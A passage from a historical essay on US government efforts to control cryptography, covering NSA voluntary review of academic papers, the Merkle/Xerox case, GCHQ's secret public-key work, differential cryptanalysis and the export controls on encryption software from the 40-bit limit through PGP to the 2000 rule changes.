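4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five. The director of the NSA appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three. All five have security clearances, so the NSA can show them its secret reasons.
5. The author and the journal decide what to do. Neither has to comply, or to take part at all.

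The review need not delay a paper submitted in parallel, because a journal's referees would read it at the same time as the NSA. The committee of five addressed the complaint about unexplained requests. An author might still not hear the reason for a request, but three committee members whom the NSA had not chosen would hear it and could say whether it was good.

The committee's opinion did not bind the author or, as Landau notes, the NSA. Pierce pointed out that the plan did not stop the government from using the arms-export rules against an author who declined to cooperate, so taking part was less voluntary than the plan implied.

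### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member to reject the plan, and wrote a minority report against any restraints. One of his objections was that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had told the House hearing that cheap microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into machines "overnight". In April 1982 he used two circuit boards to make the same point in a public television discussion, The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). One was a government-approved encryption device that nobody could export without a licence. The other was an ordinary small computer that would do the same job once someone programmed it.

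He also doubted that academic papers would do much harm. Researchers did not know which ciphers the NSA used, so they were unlikely to expose one by accident. He thought they were just as unlikely to deprive the agency of intelligence, because most systems were breakable and every important code in history had been broken. This last argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that encryption was the only effective way to protect medical and credit records, because if the NSA could expect to keep breaking published ciphers, other capable attackers could too.

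He worried most that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He also argued that withholding even a few results would damage the quality and direction of research. He suggested that the agency "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

Schwartz, who had left the NSA by then, presented the majority's side on the same programme. He used Davida's point about ignorance to argue for review, saying that scientists who did not know what the NSA did could not tell whether a paper would hurt it, and that review let them find out. He conceded that some information would still get out, but said the aim was "some incremental advantage" in limiting what reached adversaries. He reminded viewers that the group had completely rejected Inman's original proposals.

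The two sides disagreed about whether volunteering would make a law more or less likely. The NSA had told the group that it was considering asking Congress for the power to review papers. If that was a real prospect, a voluntary system might make a law unnecessary, but Davida thought it would make one easier to pass. Congress never passed such a law, but this is only weak evidence that the majority was right, because the NSA's own draft bill had made no progress anyway.

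### The National Science Foundation's advisers

A committee of outside scientists who advised the NSF on mathematics and computing also opposed the plan. In a July 1981 report, which Landau quotes, they called it "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American research on civilian cryptography. They observed that cryptography was no more dangerous than many other areas of basic research. It stood out because a single agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

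The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* describes the advisers' alternative, in which researchers would simply inform the NSA of what their papers contained. If the agency thought a paper dangerous, it could go to court. The advisers considered the difference crucial. An author who asks for the NSA's view and then ignores it has defied a security agency, even if the law allows it. Sending a copy avoids that defiance and leaves the government to decide whether its case is strong enough to put before a judge. The advisers also wanted to keep the procedures for funding science clearly separate from those for guarding secrets, because they feared that other fields would be next.

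The newspaper agreed with them in an editorial. It noted that atomic scientists had stopped publishing around 1940, when war was approaching and the government did not yet understand the implications of their work, but it saw no such urgency in cryptography.

The two sides disagreed less in practice than their language suggests. Nearly everyone was willing to let the NSA read the work early. MIT was already sending the agency its results, and Davida said on television that he would send his own papers too and that the NSA could "simply get on our mailing list". The disagreement was about whether an author should be expected to wait for an answer and act on it.

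### The record to 1984

The monthly journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) printed the plan in Denning (1981), *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*. The ACM then encouraged authors to send cryptography papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's invitation without endorsing it.

Schwartz said in April 1982 that the system had been formally running for about six months and that authors had submitted some 35 papers. The NSA had blocked none, and it had agreed minor changes to "a few" with their authors. Later that year Wallerstein put the total at about 46 and reported that the NSA had found security implications in two, and that both cases were settled to everyone's satisfaction. Landau also reports that two papers had minor changes.

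Two papers in 46 is about 4 percent. Jim Lehrer, one of the programme's hosts, asked Schwartz whether such a clean record proved the fear unfounded. Schwartz said that six months was too short a time to judge. Lehrer then asked whether the original versions would have done serious harm, and Schwartz replied that one could not really judge that, because it is usually impossible to trace who reads a paper and what they do with it. That is a fair point about cryptology, but it also means that nobody can tell from the record whether the review protected anything, only that the NSA asked for little and the authors agreed.

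The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried about setting a precedent, and above all about a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough that might slip through and do serious damage. The agency expected this risk to grow as more researchers entered the field. Parallel submission kept the burden on authors low, but it was the system's weak point, because once a manuscript has gone to a journal, editors and referees already have it, and often colleagues do too.

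RSA shows how quickly a new method could become public. According to Landau, its inventors announced it in April 1977. It was in *Scientific American* by August, and their own paper came out in a journal the following February. An NSA reviewer who received the manuscript when the journal did would have had perhaps four months before the method was on newsstands, and copies were going out by post during that time.

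In 1984 Pierce declared that the system had failed. He wrote that its intended participants had "all but officially ignored" it and that the NSA had responded by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. He took both points from James Bamford's *The Puzzle Palace*, a 1982 book about the NSA, and gave no count of papers. Wallerstein estimated that the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 submissions in roughly the first year would be about half of its output, which does not fit well with general neglect. Participation may have collapsed after 1982, but Pierce does not show that it did.

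His stronger argument was that the system could not give the NSA the uniform review of everything that it wanted. Some researchers were unhappy with the system too. In November 1982 *The New York Times* reported that a subcommittee of the university professors' association, which had had a seat on the study group, had protested that the review system and other government restrictions seriously infringed academic freedom.

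### The attempt to extend review to other sciences

Inman had meanwhile become deputy director of the CIA. In January 1982, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), he proposed that other fields follow cryptography's example. As part of ordinary peer review, scientists would ask whether their work might harm the nation, both before starting a project and before publishing it. His examples included computer hardware and software, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures. He warned that if scientists did not restrain themselves, the public would be outraged at the loss of technology to the Soviet Union, and the government might impose something worse.

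William Carey, who ran the AAAS, told The MacNeil-Lehrer Report that scientists had reacted with "consternation and disbelief". He thought Inman's list was far too general because it lumped basic science together with industrial technology. By Carey's account, Inman had since told Congress that at least 70 percent of the leakage came through high technology embedded in manufactured goods and industrial processes. Most of the rest came from applied research in industry, which left perhaps one or two percent for basic science. Carey compared research to billiards, in which one scientist's idea bounces off another's and changes with each collision. He argued that stopping even some of these exchanges would slow everybody down, and that American weapons depended on first-rate science.

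The government had no figures to answer him with. Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary at the Defense Department, said on the programme that "we simply don't know today what the proportions are". But he said that officials found examples of transferred technology in Soviet weapons wherever they looked. He also mentioned a slight possibility that the department would move some of its university research in-house if voluntary restraint failed.

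The National Academy of Sciences had just set up a panel on the question under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel published its report in the autumn of 1982. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would hinder science and weaken American technology, eventually harming security itself. The panel also recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

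The Corson panel supported a limited form of review. It wanted most university research to be free of any control and the government to classify the small part that clearly needed secrecy. Between them it saw a narrow grey area of fast-moving technologies with direct military uses, which would significantly benefit the Soviet Union in the near term and which it could not easily learn about elsewhere. For government-funded work of that kind, the panel proposed that researchers send manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency could ask for changes within 60 days but could not order them. This resembles the cryptographers' procedure, except that a contract would require researchers to submit their manuscripts.

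Wallerstein's background paper for the panel gave reasons not to copy the cryptography model in other fields. Cryptography was a small field, few papers caused trouble, and the NSA used cryptography itself, so it could judge the papers it reviewed. In most sciences, no single agency could judge how a paper would affect national security.

President Reagan settled the general policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), signed on September 21, 1985. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and said these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. Agencies had to consider whether classification was needed before they awarded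 funding, and they could not impose other restrictions on unclassified work.

This was nearly the opposite of what Inman had proposed in 1982, because it left no official category of research that was unclassified but too sensitive to publish. However, it made an exception for restrictions that Congress had written into law, so the arms-export rules remained. It also covered only federally funded research, which left out a company's own work.

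### Ralph Merkle's paper

The best-known failure of voluntary review involved a company, Xerox. In 1989 its research centre in Palo Alto employed Ralph Merkle, who as a student had found his own way to agree on keys over an open line. He had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, to run fast as software on ordinary computers. The Data Encryption Standard suited special-purpose chips but was slow in software. A fast software cipher could spread without anyone having to build or ship equipment.

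Xerox sent Merkle's paper to the NSA before publication, under the voluntary arrangement. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish the ciphers, citing national security, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But the paper had already gone to outside reviewers. One of them gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and early employee of Sun Microsystems, who posted it to an internet discussion group on cryptography in July 1989, apparently against Merkle's wishes.

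*The New York Times* reported the story on August 9 under the headline "Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections". Davida told the newspaper that the NSA had "bullied the academic community" (quoted in MDWiki's *George Davida*). The government did not prosecute Gilmore, and Merkle presented the ciphers at a leading cryptography conference the following year.

The paper got out as the NSA had predicted, through a copy already in circulation, though it was not the breakthrough the agency had feared. The case also showed that a polite request could sway Xerox, which had government contracts to consider and could decide for its employee, but not Gilmore, who had no such contracts at stake and had never agreed to anything.

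### How the system lapsed

Nobody seems to have abolished voluntary review. The two-year trial ended, Congress did not replace it, and Xerox was still using voluntary review in 1989. After that, the NSA had little reason to expect that a paper it objected to would stay private, and the main disputes moved to encryption software and commercial products. Technology's Stories treats the argument over academic papers as settled in favor of free speech a few years after Inman's speech. That roughly describes what researchers could do, but no court had ruled on it, and the Xerox case shows that the NSA could still get a paper withdrawn long afterwards.

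While it lasted, the arrangement placed very little burden on authors. They did not have to wait, nearly all of them got their papers back without a serious request, and those who received one could refuse it. Researchers would probably have been much less willing to cooperate if the NSA had objected to ten papers in 46, or had taken a year to review each one.

Pierce compared voluntary review with three earlier American attempts at voluntary censorship. In the First World War, the government asked reporters to follow its rules on military news, but this largely failed because other publications printed the same information. In 1954, the Commerce Department set up an office to discourage businessmen from sending unclassified strategic data abroad, but the office was unpopular and mostly ineffective. The Office of Censorship, however, issued a narrow code in 1941 that identified the types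 of military information an enemy could use, and wartime compliance was generally good. The NSA's requests in 1982 were about as narrow, but the country was not at war, and it took only one person outside the arrangement to publish Merkle's paper.

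## How long withheld discoveries stayed secret

Merkle's ciphers became public because copies of the paper had already left Xerox. An agency can keep a discovery secret for longer if nobody outside has seen it, but only until someone else makes the same discovery. The effect of withholding it therefore depends on how long that takes. Cryptography is one of the few fields where the dates of both the secret discovery and the public one are known.

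### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's counterpart to the NSA, provides codes for the British government and armed forces. In the 1960s the forces were struggling to manage the huge quantities of keys they needed, according to James Ellis's 1987 memoir, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Like everyone else at GCHQ, Ellis took it as obvious that two people could not communicate secretly unless they already shared a secret. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 report by an unknown author at Bell Telephone. The report proposed a telephone line on which the listener adds noise while the other party speaks. The listener can subtract the noise because he knows what he added, but an eavesdropper can't. The two parties don't need to share a secret beforehand because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

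One night in bed Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work this way, and within minutes he had proved that it could in principle. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, his secret report of January 1970, treats encryption as looking up entries in enormous tables. The recipient picks a random number, disguises it with one table and gives the result to the sender, who uses it with a second table to scramble the message. The recipient then unscrambles the message with a third table and the original number. A message of about 20 letters would need a table with 2²⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could build the system. Ellis reported that attempts to find a practical version had failed, though some had seemed "tantalisingly near to success".

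He left the search to colleagues who knew more number theory. Clifford Cocks's *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, of November 20, 1973, described a method that is essentially RSA. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends back the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11 from the earlier RSA example, the sender would raise 4 to the 33rd power instead of cubing it and get the same remainder, 31.

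Two months later, on January 21, 1974, Malcolm Williamson proposed a scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. The sender and the recipient each lock the message by raising it to a secret power, then take turns removing their locks, so the message has to be sent three times. Ellis recalls that Williamson later simplified this into the method of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman published. But Williamson did not write up the simpler version until August 10, 1976. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) explained that he had delayed partly because he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", since he could not prove that his earlier method was secure.

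Diffie and Hellman had already made the idea public at a computer conference that June, and they published their way of agreeing on a key in November. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman dated their MIT memorandum April 4, 1977. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the NSA's profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

GCHQ said nothing publicly for another twenty years. It released Ellis's memoir in December 1997, a few days after he died, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). The dates of the secret work come from GCHQ's own papers, but Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Ellis explained the silence by saying that cryptography is most valuable when potential opponents know as little as possible about it, so practitioners normally disclose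 a secret only once keeping it brings no further benefit. After 1977, though, the methods were public, so GCHQ was protecting only the fact that it had found them first.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The other secret was IBM's reasons for choosing the look-up tables in its Data Encryption Standard. This cipher encrypts 64-bit blocks in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with bits of the key and passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each turning six bits into four. The government published the whole cipher, including the tables, but not these reasons.

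A codebreaker who tries to follow a message through the rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every table. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following the difference between two messages:

1. Take two inputs, 1010 and 1001, which differ in their last two bits.
2. Combine each with the key 0110, which flips the two middle bits. The results are 1100 and 1111, which still differ in their last two bits.
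3. Any other key would also preserve the difference, so the codebreaker knows what difference enters a table without knowing the key.
4. The table changes the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. In the first S-box, the input difference 110100 produces the output difference 0010 in 8 of the 32 possible pairs. If all 16 output differences were equally common, it would do so in only 2.
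5. The codebreaker links likely changes into a path through the rounds, and then gets the target's machine to encrypt a very large number of pairs with the chosen starting difference.
6. A pair that comes out with the predicted difference has probably followed the predicted path, and this gives away information about the key.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, eventually disclosed how the team had defended the cipher. He wrote that, for any input difference, no table could produce the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. If two inputs differed in one bit, the outputs had to differ in at least two. The connections between rounds then sent each table's output bits to several others, so a small difference spread quickly. Each table it reached cut the codebreaker's chance of a correct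 prediction by at least three-quarters.

The best remaining path involved three neighbouring tables in every second round. The designers chose the tables to make this path as unlikely as they could, and got its probability down to 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234, each time. A codebreaker has to predict about twelve rounds, so the path has to work six times in a row, and the probability of that is about 1 in 160 trillion. The best published attack of this kind needs about 160 trillion chosen messages. The owner's machine would have to encrypt all of them for the attacker, which is more than a million gigabytes of text. Coppersmith considered that infeasible.

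Biham and Shamir found in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) that replacing the cipher's tables with random ones made it very easy to break, and that changing a single entry in one table could weaken it.

IBM's team knew about this technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Coppersmith writes that, after discussions with the NSA, the design rules stayed secret because publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack on many ciphers and reduced the American lead in cryptography. He does not say whether the NSA requested or demanded this. Biham and Shamir wrote that the team "had to" keep quiet for reasons of national security.

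Outsiders found the method in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of its ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of the American standard, but did not explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, using it to break the four-round version of FEAL with only 20 chosen messages, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers. Shortly before their book went to the publisher, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known about the method all along.

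### Why one secret lasted longer

| Discovery | Secret discovery | Publication by outsiders | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA or its equivalent | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key with powers | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

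Johnson gives a longer interval for RSA, saying that government cryptographers discovered it five years before the academics. Cocks's dated note is better evidence of the discovery date, unless someone else had the method before him.

The size of the field does not explain these intervals, although more researchers should mean faster rediscovery. Public cryptography was tiny when Diffie and Hellman were working on their idea, and much larger during the 1980s, while differential cryptanalysis was still secret. Knowing what to look for seems to have mattered more. After Diffie and Hellman publicly described a cipher with a public key and a private key, outsiders took ten months to find a practical one. Far fewer people could read Ellis's report, and GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from it to Cocks's note. The difference suggests that the problem was worth keeping secret as well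 as the solution, though chance may account for some of it, since each side solved the problem only once.

Researchers attacking the Data Encryption Standard also had a public question, how to break it, but this gave them little idea of where to start. They had the complete design, and in 1976 Hellman and several colleagues worked out some of IBM's rules from the published tables. The rules were hard to interpret without knowing which attack they were meant to stop. The defence probably helped to hide the attack, since anyone who experimented with differences on the full cipher would have had poor results.

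The method was much easier to find in FEAL. Biham and Shamir could break FEAL's eight-round version with about 128 chosen messages, and they credited the cipher with motivating the first version of their attack. One weakness of the secrecy was that other designers could still publish ciphers without the defence, and one of those ciphers led outsiders to the method.

### The secrets missing from the table

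The table includes both discoveries because outsiders rediscovered them and the original discoverers were later able to say so. A discovery that is still secret has no end date, so nobody can include it. Leaving out such cases makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, just as counting only people who have already died would underestimate how long people live.

Some discoveries in this field may well still be secret. When Biham and Shamir asked whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack that IBM's team had known, Coppersmith refused to say. In his 1981 lectures, Boak said that the NSA was not breaking the Data Encryption Standard, but when asked whether it could, he answered, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you". He explained that a no would reveal an upper limit on the agency's ability and a yes would reveal a lower limit. Some very short delays are probably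 missing from the record too, since an agency that loses its lead within weeks has little reason to announce it.

The intervals also measure only how long the public waited. If another government secretly found either method, the holders had a shorter lead than the table suggests. Two cases are too few for an average, and the sixteen years for differential cryptanalysis would be a poor forecast of how long the next attack will stay secret.

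### Who benefited

GCHQ seems to have gained little from its early lead in public-key cryptography, although Ellis declined to discuss specific applications. Someone had at least calculated the equipment's cost and speed, because Williamson's 1976 note was a late reply to those calculations. In 1981 Boak said that the NSA had not gone "all out" on the underlying mathematical problem, partly because it doubted the idea and partly because of the practical drawbacks. Johnson reports that the STU-III, a secure telephone, later used public-key cryptography.

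The delay kept the method from foreign governments for a few years, which presumably helped agencies that read their messages. Banks and other civilian users waited just as long, but few were yet buying encryption equipment. The closed group also missed some of what outsiders found, including the public-key ciphers that Merkle and Hellman based on another mathematical puzzle, the knapsack problem, though these proved weak. Cocks's note does not mention digital signatures, which the NSA profile lists among the foundations of internet security.

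Sixteen years of secrecy about differential cryptanalysis was probably worth much more to an intelligence agency. Designers who did not know about the attack could not defend against it, and Biham and Shamir used it to break or weaken many ciphers. They could break the 16-round version of Khafre, one of the ciphers that the NSA had asked Xerox to withhold, in about an hour on a personal computer. They could break the simplest version of Snefru, Merkle's function for giving a message a short fingerprint, in three minutes. An agency that knew the technique had an advantage against anyone using such designs. There is no public evidence that the NSA exploited it, and the agency would usually have needed a way to get messages of its choice encrypted.

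Users of the American standard were better protected, because IBM had built in the defence. But they could not know this, and many people suspected that the unexplained tables contained a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. This suspicion and the dispute over the 56-bit key hurt confidence in a cipher that was stronger than its critics realised. Coppersmith wrote partly to end the suspicion.

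The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the design rules. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, an attack on the Data Encryption Standard that needs less text than differential cryptanalysis and works with any messages whose contents the attacker knows. As far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM had no rule aimed fully at this attack, and he described a stricter rule that would have helped. If IBM had published its rules in 1977, someone might have noticed the gap years earlier, but foreign governments could have used them to strengthen their own ciphers.

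## Export licences for encryption software

Besides keeping a discovery secret, a government could slow its use by restricting the products built on it. In the mid-1990s American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. No American law limited the encryption they could sell at home, but exports fell under the same arms-export rules that had worried the Cornell speakers in 1977. Officials applied those rules to products far more often than to papers.

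### How licensing worked

The Munitions List covered any equipment or software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". A word processor that could encrypt a file was therefore a munition, like a military cipher machine. The State Department still issued the licences and consulted the NSA, but it could also object for its own reasons. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

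An exporter could try to get a product off the Munitions List by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. This asked the State Department to rule that the product belonged on the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department kept for goods with both civilian and military uses. The National Academies set out what the exporter stood to gain:

| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
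| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | General, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Equivalent foreign products | Officials may consider them | Officials must consider them |

Much of the bargaining took place before a company applied for a licence. The company would describe its product to the NSA, find out what the agency disliked and change the design. A formal application then took only a few weeks. Officials told the Academies' committee that they approved nearly all applications, while companies said they had dropped products after discouraging early talks. Both accounts can be true, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the system was. The reason for a refusal might be classified, and no independent body heard appeals. Several companies would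 speak to the committee only in confidence because they feared that speaking openly would hurt their next application.

Officials had loosened the rules in stages since 1983. By 1990 licensing for products that only checked a user's identity or detected altered data had moved to the Commerce Department. Banks could get strong encryption for money transactions, because the security agencies accepted that the world's financial system needed it. The main dispute was about software that ordinary people used to keep their messages and files secret.

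### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the government on a fast track for mass-market programs. A program qualified for the Commerce list automatically if it met these conditions:

1. It encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security, using a 40-bit key.
2. If it used a public-key method to exchange that key, the public number was no longer than 512 bits.
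3. Users could not alter the encryption or the handling of keys.
4. It passed a test in which the State Department supplied a key and some data, the company encrypted the data, and the result matched the known answer.

The State Department printed the conditions in its newsletter rather than in the government's official register, so it could change them without asking for public comment. The Academies' committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit figure, found none, and concluded that the number was probably a political compromise.

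The effect of the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose an attacker has a computer that tests a billion keys a second:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

On average the attacker finds the key halfway through. No plausible improvement in computers would help against 128 bits.

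Members of the public soon tested the 40-bit limit. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message sent through the secure order form of Netscape, maker of the leading web browser. About 120 workstations and a few larger computers found the key in eight days, after trying a little more than half the possible keys. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. Spending eight days on one order form was an inefficient way to steal credit-card numbers, but Doligez pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power, and an intelligence agency could afford more.

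*The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe, 1998) describes three public searches for keys to the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. The first, in 1997, took 78,000 computers 96 days, and the second took 50,000 computers 39 days. In July 1998, a single custom-built machine costing $210,000 in total found a key in 56 hours. There are 65,536 times fewer 40-bit keys, so a machine of the same speed would need about three seconds for the equivalent search.

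### PGP

In 1991 a US Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read encrypted messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, feared that this would become law and wanted Americans to have good encryption before it did. He missed five mortgage payments while finishing an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which he gave away. Later versions used RSA to exchange keys and a Swiss-developed cipher with a 128-bit key to encrypt the message.

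In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recalled sending PGP to two friends on June 5, 1991. One posted it to a network for peace activists. The other posted it to a Usenet newsgroup, a public internet discussion forum, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label was only advisory and had little effect, though Zimmermann thought at the time that it controlled where the posting went. Volunteers around the world began to improve the program, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in about ten languages.

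Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). A federal grand jury investigated, and that September a company received a demand for all its documents on PGP, Zimmermann and anyone acting for him since June 1991. Customs officers also questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 as he returned from a speaking tour. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, he said the officers refused his repeated requests for a lawyer. Unlicensed export carried a maximum sentence of 51 months in prison, Charles Arthur reported in The Independent.

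The law was unclear about what Zimmermann might have done wrong. If someone puts a program on an American computer and a foreigner downloads it, either might be the exporter. The Academies' committee found no formal document that settled the question, but it found a 1994 letter in which the State Department seemed to accept one of two precautions. The host computer could admit only users in the United States and Canada, or the file's name could change every few minutes, with the current name given in a notice saying that the software was for those two countries only.

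On January 11, 1996, the prosecutor, William Keane, dropped the case. IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported that his office declined to prosecute anyone over the 1991 posting and warned against drawing conclusions about policy. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, Keane also stressed that the law had not changed. Proving intent might have been difficult. Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, maintained that his client had never intentionally exported the program. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so during the investigation because saying so would have helped the prosecutor.

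The Academies' committee thought the government was really worried about the number of users. Two copies of a good program abroad would do no harm, but 20 million might. Robert Morris, who had withdrawn his paper on the M-209 while at Bell Laboratories and later worked for the NSA, gave Zimmermann another explanation in 2004. He said the agency had worried that many people would learn to build strong encryption themselves from PGP's published source code, the instructions written by its programmers.

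The investigation probably increased PGP's use. Zimmermann believed the publicity made his program more popular, and by 1996 human rights groups were using it to protect witnesses in the Balkans, Burma, Guatemala and Tibet. But the legal threat did affect people who worked on the program. When Zimmermann thanked his collaborators in print in 1995, he left out Hal Finney, who lived in the United States, because he thought naming Finney would expose him to prosecution.

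### Source code on paper

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said yes but then refused permission for a floppy disk containing the same code, and Karn challenged the refusal in court. One critic asked, "They think that terrorists can't type?" The Academies' committee was more sympathetic to the department, reasoning that typing in the code gives an adversary extra work and a chance to make mistakes, and that a policy of denial relies on many small obstacles. Permission for the disk would also have made it hard to refuse other encryption software.

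Zimmermann and MIT Press used the distinction to publish PGP's entire source code as a book. In *Author's preface to the book* (1995), he explained that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of something anyone could find in a library. The printers chose a typeface that a scanner could read. MIT Press asked for a commodity jurisdiction ruling in January 1995, got no reply, wrote again to say it would go ahead, and published the book in March. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on an answer.

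By September 1995, a mathematician at the University of Bremen had described how to recover PGP's source code from the book, in *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995). The foreword warned that exporting the book might be illegal, but international booksellers seemed to ignore this.

Activists repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 1997 with PGP 5.0, the work of a company that Zimmermann had helped to found. They bought the source code in 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, and took them to Norway to scan, according to *Publish and be scanned* in The Irish Times. About 80 volunteers then corrected the scanning errors, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997), a post to a cryptography mailing list under the pseudonym Antonomasia. In August the University of Oslo's website offered the finished code to anyone. The same code had already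 appeared on a Dutch site, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997), so the scanning did little to make it more available. It did give the activists a copy that they could say was exported legally, though it was unclear whether any court had approved the method.

In rules published in December 1996, the government left printed source code uncontrolled but kept its controls on the electronic form. It also reserved the right to restrict printed code that a computer could scan.

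### The rule changes of 1996 to 2000

Those rules were part of a wider change. On October 1, 1996, Vice President Al Gore announced that commercial encryption would no longer count as a munition. In November President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, and on December 30 the Commerce Department took over the licensing of civilian products, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). The transfer helped exporters less than the earlier comparison of the two lists suggests, because Clinton's order exempted encryption from the usual duty to consider whether equivalent products were available abroad.

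Some companies could now export 56-bit software if they accepted the government's policy of key escrow, in which someone holds copies of the keys so that the government can decrypt messages when it has legal authority. In *Prepared Statement of Philip R. Karn, Jr* (1997), Karn told Congress that the new rules made the paperwork somewhat lighter but brought no substantive relief. His employer, the telephone technology company Qualcomm, had been waiting 42 days for a State Department licence when the rules took effect. The department returned the application without a decision, and the Commerce Department took another 42 days to approve it.

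In September 1998, two months after the $210,000 machine had broken a 56-bit key, Gore dropped the escrow condition for 56-bit products and let companies export them without a licence. Companies could also export stronger products to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to health and insurance companies and, in 45 countries, to online merchants. The new rules did much less for private individuals and noncommercial groups, the people for whom Zimmermann had written PGP.

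That December the United States also persuaded other countries to tighten some of their controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among governments, then 33 of them, to coordinate exports of arms and dual-use goods. Its members freed products with keys of up to 56 bits but agreed to control mass-market software, previously exempt, if its keys were longer than 64 bits. The new control partly answered the complaint that American companies were losing sales to less regulated foreign ones. The agreement had no direct legal force, and according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*, each member's old rules stayed in effect until it wrote the changes into its own law.

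In August 1999 an official advisory committee on encryption exports recommended raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits. On September 16 the White House announced that it would remove the limit on key length altogether, for reasons that are still disputed. Under the rules of January 14, 2000, a company could export encryption of any strength to most foreign customers once the Bureau of Export Administration had reviewed the product. The bureau still required reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned. Authors could post openly available source code, such as PGP's, without a licence, but they had to tell the government where it was.

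A rule of March 2021 cut back the paperwork. It ended the requirement to email the Commerce Department and the NSA about openly published encryption code, except code that uses non-standard cryptography. It also dropped the annual report for most mass-market products. Makers of many other encryption products must still file that report. For some of the more sensitive products, they need a government review before export and must report sales twice a year.

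### Weaker products at home

The rules applied only to exports, but they also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Netscape offered two versions of its browser. The one sold in American shops had 128-bit encryption, while the one on the internet had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Most American users had the weaker version because downloading was much easier. Microsoft shipped one of its Windows systems worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often did not.

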